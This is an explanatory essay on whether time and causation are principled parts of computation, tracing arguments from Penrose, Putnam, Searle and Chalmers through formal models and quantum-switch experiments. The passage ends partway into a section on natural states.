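# Are time and causality principled parts of computation, or arbitrary leftovers from physics?

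## What is the charge that computational theories of mind keep time and causality arbitrarily?

Computational theories of mind hold that a mind depends on the computation a system carries out, whatever the system is made of. If a brain thinks because of its pattern of activity, then a silicon machine with the same pattern thinks too. These theories treat mass, electric charge and energy as irrelevant to having a mind. Most of them still require the system's states to follow one another in time, and earlier states to cause later ones. Critics have asked what justifies that requirement, because time and causation seem to belong to physics as much as mass does.

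The dispute rests on a distinction between abstract and concrete things. A concrete thing, such as the clock on a particular wall, has a location and a history and can affect other things, while an abstract object, such as the number four, is usually thought to have none of these features. Computations can be abstract or concrete. An abstract computation is a mathematical object consisting of a set of states and rules for passing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains that the mathematical theory of computation studies objects such as Turing machines without regard to any physical device. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing defined in the 1930s, manipulates symbols on a tape under finitely many instructions. Laptops, and perhaps brains, perform concrete computations. A physical system implements an abstract computation when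 it carries that computation out.

Philosophers disagree about what this relation requires. Platonists hold that mathematical objects exist independently of minds and the physical world, so they have to explain how a physical system can implement one. Their opponents treat the mathematics as a description, and have to explain what it takes for a system to fit it.

One abstract computation can have many implementations. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, points out that Turing machines do not exist in real time or space, and that the same machine can take the form of modern circuitry, Victorian gears and levers, or a person working with pencil and paper. Beer cans could stand for the symbol 1 and a roll of toilet paper for the tape. These are the same machine because they share a structure, not a physical property. Philosophers call the corresponding idea about minds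 multiple realizability: one mental state, such as a particular pain, could occur in different materials. Computational functionalism adds that the materials must implement the same computation. Peter D. Jones, an essayist quoted at length in David Nyman's mailing-list post *Re: Dreaming On* (2009), summarized the view as holding that physical differences make no mental difference unless they make a computational difference.

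### One counter in three materials

A two-bit counter is about the smallest computation that shows the difficulty. It has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. At each step the right-hand bit flips, and the left-hand bit flips if the right-hand bit was 1. In symbols, this rule sends the state (a, b) to (a ⊕ b, 1 − b), where ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Starting from 00, the counter goes to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00.

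An engineer can build the counter as a circuit from two flip-flops, components that each hold one of two voltages until a signal switches them. A clockmaker can build it from two brass wheels with two positions each. A spring moves the right-hand wheel at every tick, and a peg on that wheel pushes the left-hand wheel whenever the right-hand one returns from 1 to 0. A printer can put the same sequence on paper as a five-line table.

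All three objects contain distinguishable items that stand for the four states, in the same order. The table is a trace, the complete list of states that one run passes through. Because the counter takes no input and its loop passes through every state, the trace is also enough to work out the whole rule, and somebody who had only the paper could rebuild the circuit. A trace would not be enough for most programs, which contain if-then branches that a given run never enters. Jones makes this point about recordings generally: two different algorithms can follow the same path on one occasion and differ in the branches they did not take.

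But the circuit and the clockwork have temporal and causal features that the paper lacks. The circuit is in state 01 before it is in state 10, while the lines of the table all exist at once. Being in state 01 also helps cause the circuit to enter state 10 at the next clock signal, while the ink in one line has no effect on the ink in the next. A counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if things had been different, shows this causal difference. If someone had forced the circuit from 01 into 11, it would have gone on to 00, but if someone had printed 11 over the second line of the table, the third line would still read 10.

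Schweizer would dispute the claim that the circuit and the clockwork compute but the table does not. He writes out a Turing machine's addition of 2 and 1 as eleven successive states of the tape, and counts the written sequence as a genuine implementation. No entry causes the next, and once the sequence is complete he sees no temporal connection between the entries either. So even among people who study physical computation, excluding the written table requires an argument.

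### The charge in four premises

The complaint against computational theories of mind runs as follows.

1. The theories drop mass, charge and energy, because only the structure of a system's states matters to its computation.
2. Succession in time and causation are physical features too.
3. The theories keep succession and causation, and demand them of anything that is to have a mind.
4. Without a rule that separates succession and causation from the features the theories drop, keeping them is arbitrary.

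Classing succession and causation as physical features depends on the contrast between the circuit and the abstract counter. In the abstract counter, 10 comes after 01 in the way that 3 comes after 2. Nothing in it happens before anything else or causes anything. If that is right, succession and causation belong to the physical device, whether metal or brass, as its weight and temperature do.

Time has at least three parts that a theory could treat separately: the order of events, their duration, and whether they happen at the same time. Computational theories of mind already mostly ignore duration. If a circuit takes a billion steps a second and a clockwork takes one, few people would say that this makes their computations different. One of the two voices in *Against functionalism*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, notes that a computation in itself has no running time in seconds. It has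 a time complexity, which measures how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. But *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* distinguishes a theoretical version of the view, which has no condition on speed, from a practical version, in which the simulation of a brain must run as fast as the real world.

Theories also differ over causation. The simplest account of implementation, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, requires only that a system's physical states follow one another in a way that mirrors the abstract states. David Chalmers and others add that each physical state must cause the next, largely to block triviality arguments, according to which almost any object implements almost any computation. Succession therefore has wider support than causation, and an argument for requiring one may not justify requiring the other.

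The four premises don't imply that computational theories are false. A theory could be right to require causation even if its defenders had no good reason for requiring it. Whether a defender can answer the charge depends largely on why they dropped mass. If they dropped it because only structure matters, they will have trouble excluding the printed table, which has the structure. If they dropped it because mass makes no difference to how a system's states cause one another, they have a better answer, because causation was part of their standard from the start. The critic will then ask why that standard is correct.

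### Who has made the charge, and why

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made this charge early and plainly. Penrose (1990), summarising his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), directs it at strong AI, by which he means the view that enacting a suitable algorithm is enough for consciousness. He first explains the view's appeal. The atoms in a body are replaceable, and any two particles of the same kind are identical, so a person seems to be a pattern of information. With the right software, any general-purpose computer can also do the work of any other, so the hardware seems not to matter.

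Penrose then asks whether matter has to move at every step, or whether a static printed description of the procedure might be enough for awareness. If the nature of the material is irrelevant, he asks, why must there be any material? Perhaps the timeless Platonic existence of the algorithm would be enough, but if so, where does consciousness get its temporal quality? He complains that the proponents of strong AI have not properly addressed these questions.

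Penrose wanted to make strong AI look unfinished, not to defend the idea of conscious tables. He believes that conscious thought is not algorithmic and depends on undiscovered physics between the quantum and the everyday scale. In another passage, quoted in *Chalmers, Penrose and Searle on the (Implicit) Platonism and Dualism* (2022), he calls it "profoundly unclear" which physical actions count as enacting an algorithm. The philosopher Aaron Sloman's long review of Penrose's book, *The emperor's real mind* (1992), separates eight versions of the strong AI thesis. Sloman considers the versions that Penrose attacks too strong to be worth attacking or defending, and finds the weaker ones still problematic. If he is right, the charge needs restating for each weaker version, and some of them may explicitly require a physical process.

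The same issue came up repeatedly on the Everything List, a mailing list about computation, physics and the nature of reality. Jones's essays, some of which date from 2003 to 2006, consider an argument that runs in the opposite direction from Penrose's. According to this argument, a program is a string of 1s and 0s and therefore a number, numbers exist Platonically, and a mind is a kind of program, so every possible mind already exists and the physical universe is unnecessary. Jones objects that computational theories concern processes running on material computers. He argues that anyone who claims minds exist Platonically must first show that causality and dynamism are inessential. Jones therefore puts the burden of proof on Platonists who drop these features, while Penrose puts it on computationalists who keep them, and neither choice is obviously fair.

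A contributor who signed as Kelly accepted Jones's burden. Kelly (2009), in *Consciousness is information?*, asks what anyone gains by assigning consciousness to a computational process instead of to the information it produces. Many different programs could simulate the same brain, and what they share is that brain's state at each moment. Kelly concludes that causal structure is an "implementation detail", useful for running and interpreting a simulation but unnecessary for experience. *irrelevance of causality* (2009), a blog post that Kelly cites, reaches the same conclusion. Brent Meeker, another contributor, objected that information is atemporal, so it leaves the sequence in conscious experience unexplained. Kelly answered that change does not require time, since the height of a sloping line changes along its length even though nothing happens.

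*The conscious tape*, a LessWrong post by a self-described computationalist, makes the charge by describing an explanation of consciousness that keeps switching between two positions. If consciousness is something a computation produces, then a machine could write the result on a tape, and the tape, or the information on it, would be conscious. If consciousness is the process of computing, then two algorithms with identical outputs could differ in consciousness, and a purely computational analysis can't account for that difference. Computationalists already accept replacing neurons with Tinkertoys, the wooden construction toy, and the post argues that replacing a running process with a static record is no greater a change. It offers no solution. *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* raises a similar problem with a recording of a simulated woman, Mary. It seems absurd to call the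 recorded Mary conscious, but the premises make it awkward to say she isn't.

*Against functionalism* uses the same gap to argue that consciousness may depend on more of the physics than computational theories keep. In its dialogue, a sceptic observes that a causal graph of a bat hitting a ball may well describe the momentum involved, but a copy of the graph rebuilt in a computer will not have that momentum. The sceptic asks why consciousness should carry over when momentum does not. The other speaker concedes that some properties do not carry over, but replies that those properties lie outside the computation. The sceptic answers that the processes behind consciousness could depend on exactly those properties, and the two reach an impasse.

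### Three ways to answer

A theorist without a rule can be consistent by dropping time and causation too, so that abstract structures suffice for minds. The blog post *mathematical consciousness*, inspired by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, reaches this view in steps. First, a computer simulates ten minutes of a brain's activity as a sequence of very long numbers in memory. Running the program at half speed should change nothing for the simulated person, and neither should replacing it with a program that only reads the stored numbers off a disk in order. Then a human writes the numbers on paper, then writes only the first number, from which fixed rules determine the rest, and finally writes nothing, because the numbers exist anyway. The post accepts the last step and concludes that the universe is itself a timeless mathematical construct. Applied to the two-bit counter, the same argument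 moves from the circuit to the table and then to the rule alone.

Another way to be consistent is to bring back more of the physics. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* treats intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something, as a product of causal features of the brain, and denies that running a program is ever enough to produce it. Jones uses two keys to illustrate how materials could matter. A brass key opens a door as well as an iron one, but it can't replace the iron one where magnetism matters. If consciousness is more like magnetism than like opening a door, computational theories were wrong to drop the material, and there is nothing special about their having kept time and causation.

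The remaining option is to find a rule that justifies stopping the abstraction at causal structure. Chalmers compares a program to a recipe and its implementation to the cooking. The program is a syntactic object, while the implementation is a concrete system with internal causes and effects, and he holds that consciousness arises because of them. He also argues that consciousness is an organizational invariant, meaning that it survives any change of material that preserves the pattern of causal interaction.

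Each of these options makes it harder to keep something computationalists want. Percy (2024) argues that every computational account of consciousness he examines has to weaken its causal relevance, its neutrality about materials, or its ability to avoid implying that minds are nearly everywhere. Dropping causation threatens causal relevance and probably also makes that implication harder to avoid, while restoring physics reduces neutrality about materials. A rule that stops at causal structure would preserve all three, which explains its appeal, but it needs a justification beyond listing the features its defenders already wanted to keep. The most natural candidate is to keep whatever the definition of computation mentions, which works only if the definition includes time and causation.

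## Do time and causality appear in the mathematics of computation?

The definition of a Turing machine is the obvious place to look for time and causation. The machine is a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of an internal state and a symbol under the reading head, and specifies the symbol to write, whether to move left, move right or halt, and the next internal state. A configuration consists of the machine's internal state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head. Together the rules define a function N that assigns exactly one next configuration N(c) to every configuration c in which the machine has not halted. A run on a given input is a sequence c₀, c₁, c₂, … where c₀ is the starting configuration for that input and cₜ₊₁ = N(cₜ).

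A simple machine adds 1 to a number written as a row of 1s. When its head is on a 1, it leaves the 1 alone and moves right. When its head is on a blank square, it writes a 1 and halts. Its run on the row 11 has four configurations, c₀ to c₃. The head is on the first 1 in c₀, on the second 1 in c₁, and on the blank square after them in c₂. In c₃, the row is 111 and the machine has halted.

In the definition, a step number is only a natural number that gives a place in a list, although people naturally describe a computation as something that happens. The "next" function N is a set of ordered pairs, and it pairs c₁ with c₂ just as the squaring function pairs 3 with 9. Like the abstract two-bit counter, the definition contains no durations or causes. It does contain something close to counterfactuals, since N has values for configurations that a particular run never reaches, but these are only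 more pairs in the same set.

### A run as a single number

The logician Stephen Kleene found a way to state facts about program runs without appearing to describe a process. Programs and traces are finite strings of symbols, so a fixed coding scheme can give each one a number. Kleene's T predicate is a relation among three natural numbers. T(e, x, y) is true when y encodes the complete trace of a halting run of program number e on input x.

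Suppose program e subtracts 1 from its input until it reaches 0, then halts. On input 2 its trace is 2, 1, 0. We can encode a list as a single number by adding 1 to each entry and using the results as exponents of the successive primes 2, 3 and 5. The trace becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360, so T(e, 2, 360) is true. Anyone can check this by factoring 360, recovering the list, and confirming that it starts with the input, goes down by 1 each time and ends at 0. T(e, 2, 24) is false, because 24 = 2³ × 3¹ encodes the list 2, 0, which skips 1.

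"Program e halts on input 2" now means that there is a number y for which T(e, 2, y) is true. This is the same sort of statement as "there is a prime between 20 and 25", and its truth does not depend on anyone running the program. The order of the entries still matters, but only as an arithmetic property of y. The number 2250 = 2¹ × 3² × 5³ encodes the same three entries backwards, so T(e, 2, 2250) is false.

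Kleene's T predicate shows that a theory of computation can be stated without time, but it leaves open whether the theory is about timeless relations or about the processes they describe. An astronomer can likewise describe a planet's orbit as a timeless function from numbers to positions, even though the planet moves. The analogy is imperfect, because the planet moves whether or not anyone does the mathematics, while a Turing machine has no history unless somebody builds one.

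### Axioms that mention time and causality

Two well-known sets of axioms explicitly use the language of time and causality. The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich proposed one of them to characterize classical algorithms, which are deterministic procedures that work in separate steps. *A more abstract bounded exploration postulate* (Gurevich and Yavorskaya, 2022) restates his "sequential time" postulate. Under this postulate, an algorithm A has a nonempty set of states S(A), a nonempty subset of initial states I(A), and a map τ from S(A) to itself, called the one-step transformation. The two-bit counter satisfies the postulate with its four states and its update rule.

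Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, calls the postulate "self-evident, almost trivial". Even a map that jumped in one step from any question to its correct answer would satisfy it, whether or not a Turing machine could work out the answer. Two further postulates rule out such maps. They require that states be structures in the logician's sense, and that each step explore only a bounded part of the state, picked out by a fixed set of expressions. Gurevich proved that every algorithm meeting these conditions behaves exactly like some abstract state machine, a general kind of program he had defined. Nachum Dershowitz and Gurevich then added a fourth postulate, which keeps hidden information out of the initial states, and derived the Church–Turing thesis in its original sense, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules.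 Gurevich recalls that the first two postulates came to him right away, while the bound on exploration took years. The "time" in the postulates is little more than a decision to treat an algorithm as a function applied repeatedly.

A later extension, *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007), has a "causality relation" for algorithms that query their environment. In each state, the relation links the answers received so far to the queries the algorithm issues. For example, a login program might ask for a password only after it has a username. The relation is again a set of pairs, and it represents possible exchanges with the environment without including what makes the environment reply.

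Turing's student Robin Gandy wanted axioms for machines instead of human clerks. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) sets out his four principles. Three require a device to have a finite description, parts nested to a bounded depth, and a unique way of being reassembled from those parts. The fourth, local causality, requires the next state of any region to depend only on the present state of a finite neighbourhood. In a row of lamps, for example, each lamp might light up exactly when its two neighbours differ, so lamps 9 and 11 determine what lamp 10 does next. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can simulate every device that obeys the four principles. Without local causality the proof fails, because one part could respond at once to an unlimited number of others.

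Gandy justified local causality by appealing to relativity, which rules out instantaneous action at a distance. But his proof uses only the facts about which parts of one configuration determine which parts of the next. Ladha and colleagues note that Turing had justified a similar limit from the experience of a human clerk, and Gurevich's bound on exploration relies on neither human experience nor relativity. Physical causation is therefore part of one argument for the condition, not part of the condition itself.

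*Practical intractability* (2012) uses the name Thesis P for the separate claim that discrete, deterministic mechanical devices satisfy Gandy's principles. Thesis P is about the physical world, so it could be false without affecting the theorem. Gurevich considers Gandy's attempt unsuccessful, particularly because it leaves out distributed computing, while Ladha and colleagues find it hard to imagine a buildable device that violates the principles.

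### How much order is essential?

A Turing machine puts all its steps in a single line, but other formalisms do not. In the lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s, computing means rewriting an expression, and several parts of an expression may be ready for rewriting at once. The expression (λx. x × x)(1 + 2) applies a squaring function to 1 + 2, with ordinary arithmetic standing in for longer expressions of the calculus. Here are two ways to reduce it:

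- Argument first: (λx. x × x)(1 + 2) → (λx. x × x)(3) → 3 × 3 → 9
- Function first: (λx. x × x)(1 + 2) → (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) → 3 × (1 + 2) → 3 × 3 → 9

Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 that this agreement holds in general. If two orders of rewriting turn one expression into different intermediate expressions, further rewriting can always turn both into the same expression, so no expression has two different final results. The order can still determine whether the rewriting ever finishes. Let Ω be an expression that rewrites to itself forever. Applying the function first turns (λx. 5)(Ω) into 5 in one step, but trying to finish the argument first never gives a result.

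Lambda calculus, Turing machines and the general recursive functions all define the same class of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that logicians took this as evidence that they had defined "algorithm" correctly. But the formalisms agree only on which output goes with each input. If a computation were just that pairing, it would have no order or duration, and a large enough lookup table would be the same computation as the program it replaced. A functionalist who cares how a system gets from input to output needs a more detailed description than a computable function provides, and there is no agreed choice. *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* (2020) reports a debate, involving Moschovakis, Blass and Gurevich, over whether machines can adequately define algorithms at all.

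Boolean circuits are a middle case. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT from its inputs. Five gates can compute the two-bit counter's update rule. Four of them compute a ⊕ b. One computes a OR b, another computes a AND b, a NOT gate inverts a AND b, and a final AND gate combines the inverted value with a OR b. The fifth gate, a NOT gate, computes 1 − b.

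Someone evaluating these gates one at a time could take them in 120 orders. In 15 of those orders, every gate has its inputs ready when its turn comes, and all 15 give the same answer. The circuit determines only which values depend on which, not which of the 15 orders to use. The gate for 1 − b, for example, comes neither before nor after any of the other four. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

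### The quantum switch

A circuit's order may be partial, but it is fixed before the computation begins. *Quantum computations without definite causal structure* (Chiribella, D'Ariano and colleagues, 2009) describes a computation that quantum theory allows but whose order is not fixed in advance. Its quantum switch takes two black-box operations, A and B, which a user can apply but not inspect. The switch applies both to a target system in an order set by a control qubit, a quantum system that can be in state 0, state 1 or a superposition of the two. A acts before B if the control is in state 0, and B acts before A if it is in state 1. If the control is in a superposition, the target undergoes both orders in superposition.

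Suppose that A and B are reversible and the target starts in state ψ. Writing BA for "A first, then B", an equal superposition in the control leads to the final state

(|0⟩BAψ + |1⟩ABψ)/√2.

The same state looks different in terms of two other control states, |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2:

½|+⟩(BA + AB)ψ + ½|−⟩(BA − AB)ψ.

Suppose we know that either AB = BA or AB = −BA, but not which. If AB = BA, the |−⟩ term vanishes, and if AB = −BA, the |+⟩ term vanishes. We can therefore find out which is true by using each box once and measuring the control. A circuit with a fixed order has to use at least one box twice, as the review *Indefinite Quantum Causality* (Costa, Rubino and colleagues, 2026) explains.

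Chiribella and colleagues proved that no fixed-order circuit can reproduce the switch with a single use of each box, because such a circuit could also send a qubit back in time. One extra use is enough when the operations are reversible, so they concluded that the switch adds no power in terms of complexity theory. It can still reduce the number of uses. Costa and colleagues describe a family of problems with n boxes that a larger switch solves using each box once, while any causally ordered algorithm needs at least 2n − 2 uses in total. The switch is much harder to imitate when the operations are noisy. If the target has n qubits and one operation is used once, an ordered circuit needs at least 2ⁿ uses of the other, and nobody knows whether any finite number is enough.

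Physicists have built quantum switches out of photons since 2015. *Experimental Verification of an Indefinite Causal Order* (2016) introduced a direct test using a causal witness, a measured quantity that cannot pass a certain limit if the process has a definite causal order. *Indefinite causal order in a quantum switch* (Goswami, 2018) reported a value 18 standard deviations beyond the limit. These tests assume that the quantum description of the apparatus is correct. *Towards an Experimental Device-Independent Verification of Indefinite Causal Order* (2025) and *Experimental device-independent certification of indefinite causal order* (2025) drop that assumption and use only the observed correlations, although the first acknowledges loopholes.

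One weakness of the earlier experiments was that nobody could read a measurement made inside the switch until the photon had left it. In *Time-Delocalized Local Measurements in an Indefinite Causal Order*, Valibouse, Cladera-Rosselló and colleagues (2026) coupled the photon to a second photon, which carries the result and stays in the laboratory of "Bob", one of the two parties inside the switch. They still found a witness value of about −0.305, and a negative value certifies indefinite order.

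Their description of the method also shows why the interpretation is contested. The photon interacts with the two parties at two definite times. At the earlier time it meets Alice, the other party, in one branch of the superposition and Bob in the other, and at the later time the branches are reversed. Valibouse and colleagues count Bob's two interactions as one measurement spread over two times. Critics count four events in ordinary order and call the experiment a simulation. Costa and colleagues accept that every existing experiment can be described as a quantum state evolving through ordinary time, but they deny that this settles the order of the operations. They cite an argument that a counter attached to each device would register exactly one use.

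The order can also be definite under a different interpretation of quantum theory, de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which particles always have positions and a wave guides their motion. Drezet (2026) shows in *Indefinite causal order with definite Bohmian trajectories for the quantum switch* that, in this theory, each particle passes through the operations in one order and only the guiding wave involves both orders. He argues that the device-independent tests don't exclude this, because the theory allows influences between distant places.

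The switch shows that a precise theory of computation need not give A and B a fixed order, but not that computation can do without order altogether, since in each branch one operation acts on the other's result. Some purely mathematical models go further. Costa and colleagues describe classical circuits, due to Baumeler and Wolf, whose gates need no causal order as long as the connections never produce a contradiction. These circuits efficiently solve exactly the yes-or-no problems in which every answer, yes or no, has a unique checkable proof. These problems include a yes-or-no version of factoring whole numbers. So a model can drop the order of its gates and still have a definite, limited power, though each gate's output depends on its input.

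### What step counts measure

Complexity theory, which studies the resources that problems require, measures time in steps, not seconds. The class P, for example, contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in at most p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial such as n² or n³. This time is the index of the last configuration in the run. The machine that adds 1 to a row of n 1s has a running time of n + 1.

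Ladha and colleagues argue that theorists associate feasible computation with time more than with other resources because time bounds the others, not because it is intrinsically special. For example, a Turing machine can reach at most one new square of tape per step, so a limit on steps also limits memory. They add that Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, whose 1965 papers made P prominent, both found it difficult to say what an atomic step is. Step counts can also vary, as in the two reductions to 9 above, which took three and four steps. These problems mostly don't affect P, because switching between reasonable kinds of machine changes the count by no more than a polynomial.

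Circuits have two natural measures. Size is the number of gates, and depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate needs the previous gate's result. The counter's update circuit has size 5 and depth 3. Depth is closer to the ordinary meaning of time because it is the number of rounds needed when independent gates can work at once, but it is also a count.

The standard models therefore require a dependency order, and perhaps a theorist could call that order time. "Depends on" is one-directional and transitive, like "earlier than", but so is "less than" among numbers. The direction of a dependency can also be a matter of how someone writes the rule. The counter's rule, for example, is reversible: given the next state (a′, b′), the previous one has b = 1 − b′ and a = a′ ⊕ b. Read backwards, the same pairs of states define a counter that counts down, and nothing in the pairs marks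 one reading as forwards. An AND gate does have a direction of its own, because an output of 0 leaves three possible inputs, but that direction comes from lost information, not from time passing.

If this order counts as time, then the printed table of the counter also has time in it, and so does the number 360. A computationalist who wants to exclude the table can't do so from the definition of computation alone, because causation isn't part of that definition. The requirement of causation must come from somewhere else, most likely from the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out.

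## Why do accounts of physical computation require causation?

Causation becomes relevant when we ask whether a physical system implements a computation. When an engineer says that a circuit is running the two-bit counter, there must be some way for that claim to be false. On the simplest account, a system runs the counter as long as its states occur in the right order under some labelling, so even a rock runs it.

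### How a rock comes to count

Hilary Putnam set out the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through it in detail. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states for seven minutes, but the two-bit counter works just as well. He assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it. The rest is bookkeeping:

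1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:08 and divide the period into eight intervals of a minute each.
2. For each interval, collect all the total states that the rock passes through. Call these collections s₁ to s₈. Since no total state recurs, the collections don't overlap, and the rock is in exactly one of them at any moment.
3. Let 00 be the state "s₁ or s₅", 01 the state "s₂ or s₆", 10 the state "s₃ or s₇" and 11 the state "s₄ or s₈".
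4. Read off the labels. The rock is in 00 at 12:00, 01 at 12:01, 10 at 12:02, 11 at 12:03, and back in 00 at 12:04.

The rock completes the counter's loop twice in eight minutes. Grouping its states differently would make the same rock run any other automaton that takes no input, and the intervals could be seconds or centuries. If running the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of the mind.

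Chalmers thinks some critics misread Putnam when they object that his states change with time. Putnam uses time only to choose which total states go into each collection, and each collection is then a fixed region in the space of the rock's possible states.

Putnam also argued that being in one labelled state causes the rock to enter the next. His reason was that someone who knew the laws of nature, the rock's total state and everything acting on it from outside could work out its whole history. He was therefore trying to satisfy a causal requirement rather than exploiting the lack of one.

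Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, gives a shorter argument with a similar conclusion. He says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. Searle allows that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentions causal relations among program states, could probably prevent this. But he thinks the deeper problem is that anything counts as a computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to it, and that this assignment always depends on an observer. A carburettor, by contrast, is defined by a physical effect that only some materials can produce.

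### Chalmers's definition

Chalmers answers both arguments with a stricter account of implementation. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, considers an automaton M whose rules have the form (S, I) → (S′, O′). Each rule takes an internal state and an input to a new internal state and an output. A physical system P implements M if there is a mapping f from P's states, inputs and outputs to M's such that, for every rule of M:

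if P is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and to produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

The rock's transitions are not reliable. It went from s₁ to s₂ under the particular sunlight and draughts of that morning. If a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock might have entered a total state that has no label. Putnam's all-knowing observer avoids this only by knowing in advance what will act on the rock during the next minute. Chalmers calls that illegitimate, because fixing all the later influences is not much different from fixing the later state.

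The definition also covers rules that a run doesn't use. The plain counter has no such rules, because its loop passes through all four states. Suppose we add a reset button that sends the counter to 00. The counter now has eight rules, one for each state with the button pressed and one for each state without. If nobody presses the button between 12:00 and 12:08, the run uses only four of them. A circuit with a working button would have gone to 00 if someone had pressed it, but Putnam's labelling matches the rock only to the run in which nobody did, and nothing in that labelling gives the rock a corresponding disposition.

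In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends against Chalmers the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This would still be a problem for computational theories of mind if, as Tim Maudlin has argued, the rules an automaton doesn't use during a run make no difference to experience.

Putnam had anticipated a different objection about counterfactuals. He considered the statement that if the system had not been in state A, it would not have gone into state B. Its truth depends on which possible situations are most similar to the actual one, and he found this notion of similarity too vague to use. Chalmers's conditionals don't require ranking situations by similarity. For one to be true, a system in state A must go into state B in all situations, or nearly all, much as a law of gravity must hold for all pairs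 of masses.

### What a clock and a dial can do

After refuting Putnam's argument, Chalmers repairs it by proving that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, with all the automaton's transitions reliably caused. The clock is a part that goes through a fixed sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whichever of its many positions someone puts it.

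The clock alone is enough to implement the counter. We can label the first tick 00, the second 01, the third 10, the fourth 11, the fifth 00, and so on, and each clock state really does cause the next. The dial handles states that a run never reaches. Suppose an automaton alternates between A and B if it starts in either of them, and between C and D if it starts in either of those. We can label the ticks A, B, A, B when the dial is at position 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at position 2. The object may always stay at position 1, but if someone had turned the dial to position 2, it would have alternated between C and D as the rules require. The proof needs a clock that never runs out of new states, which Chalmers doesn't regard as especially unrealistic.

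Requiring reliable causation therefore excludes Putnam's rock but not a rock with a clock in it. Chalmers responds that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Their states form one or more unbranching lines, each ending in a loop, so it hardly matters if a wristwatch implements all of them. This response protects computational theories of mind, but only by changing the kind of automaton they use.

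Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Suppose an object has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a growing list of everything received so far. Each history of inputs then produces a different physical state, which we can label with the state the automaton would have reached after the same history. If the object also has a dial for the unreached states, it implements any automaton that has the same outward behaviour.

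Chalmers describes two devices that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does so immediately, while the other first exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime. If we attach a memory and a dial to the simpler device, it implements the prime-testing automaton. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows. It would also mean that two people who behaved identically had the same mental life, provided they carried a video camera and a dial. This definition therefore gives almost no role to internal organization, which functionalists want to matter.

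### Automata with parts

Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose overall state is a list of components, each with its own value. For example, each square of a Turing machine's tape is a component. In an implementation, each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The rules must also hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

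The two-bit counter shows why this is harder to fake when its bits are treated as separate components. Suppose each half of a rock contains a clock that stands for one bit. The left half goes through states l₁, l₂, l₃ and l₄, which we label 0, 0, 1 and 1. The right half goes through r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, which we label 0, 1, 0 and 1. Together, the labels give the correct sequence of 00, 01, 10 and 11. But if the left half had been in l₁ while the right half was in r₂, the combined label would have been 01, and the next should have been 10. The left clock runs independently of the right one, so it would have gone on to l₂, which is labelled 0, and the counter's rule would have been broken. In the clockwork counter, the peg on the right-hand wheel would have pushed the left-hand wheel to 1.

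Chalmers estimates how demanding the requirement is for an automaton with 1,000 components and 10 possible values for each, which gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states. The rules impose at least one constraint for each state, and each constraint picks out one of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible next states. The chance that an arbitrary set of states satisfies all the constraints is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The same calculation for the two-bit counter gives one chance in 4⁴, or 256.

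This estimate assumes that the labels are fixed beforehand, whereas Putnam chooses them afterwards. For four physical states, choosing the labels freely raises the chance from 1 in 256 to 6 in 256, because any loop through all four states then works. With 10¹⁰⁰⁰ physical states, the chance remains negligible. A Putnam-style argument needs a system with many more physical states than the automaton has, so that physical states can be grouped together.

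Chalmers describes such a system, in which every component stores a copy of all the previous components and the input at each step. Every component then carries a complete record of the past, so we can label it to suit any automaton. But a system with three components triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No realistic object could keep growing like this for long, and Chalmers thinks it is probably physically impossible. He still believes that such a system, if it existed, should not count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a single uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the states to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he leaves the details open.

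He also worries that requiring components to occupy separate regions may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory is still computing when it moves the value of a variable from one physical location to another. But if any grouping of global states could count as a component, an automaton with parts would be as easy to implement as one without them.

### Would natural states do the work instead?

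An obvious objection to Putnam's rock is that the state "s₁ or s₅" is odd, because s₁ and s₅ have nothing in common except that grouping them suits the argument. A rule that allowed only natural states would exclude the rock without appealing to causation.

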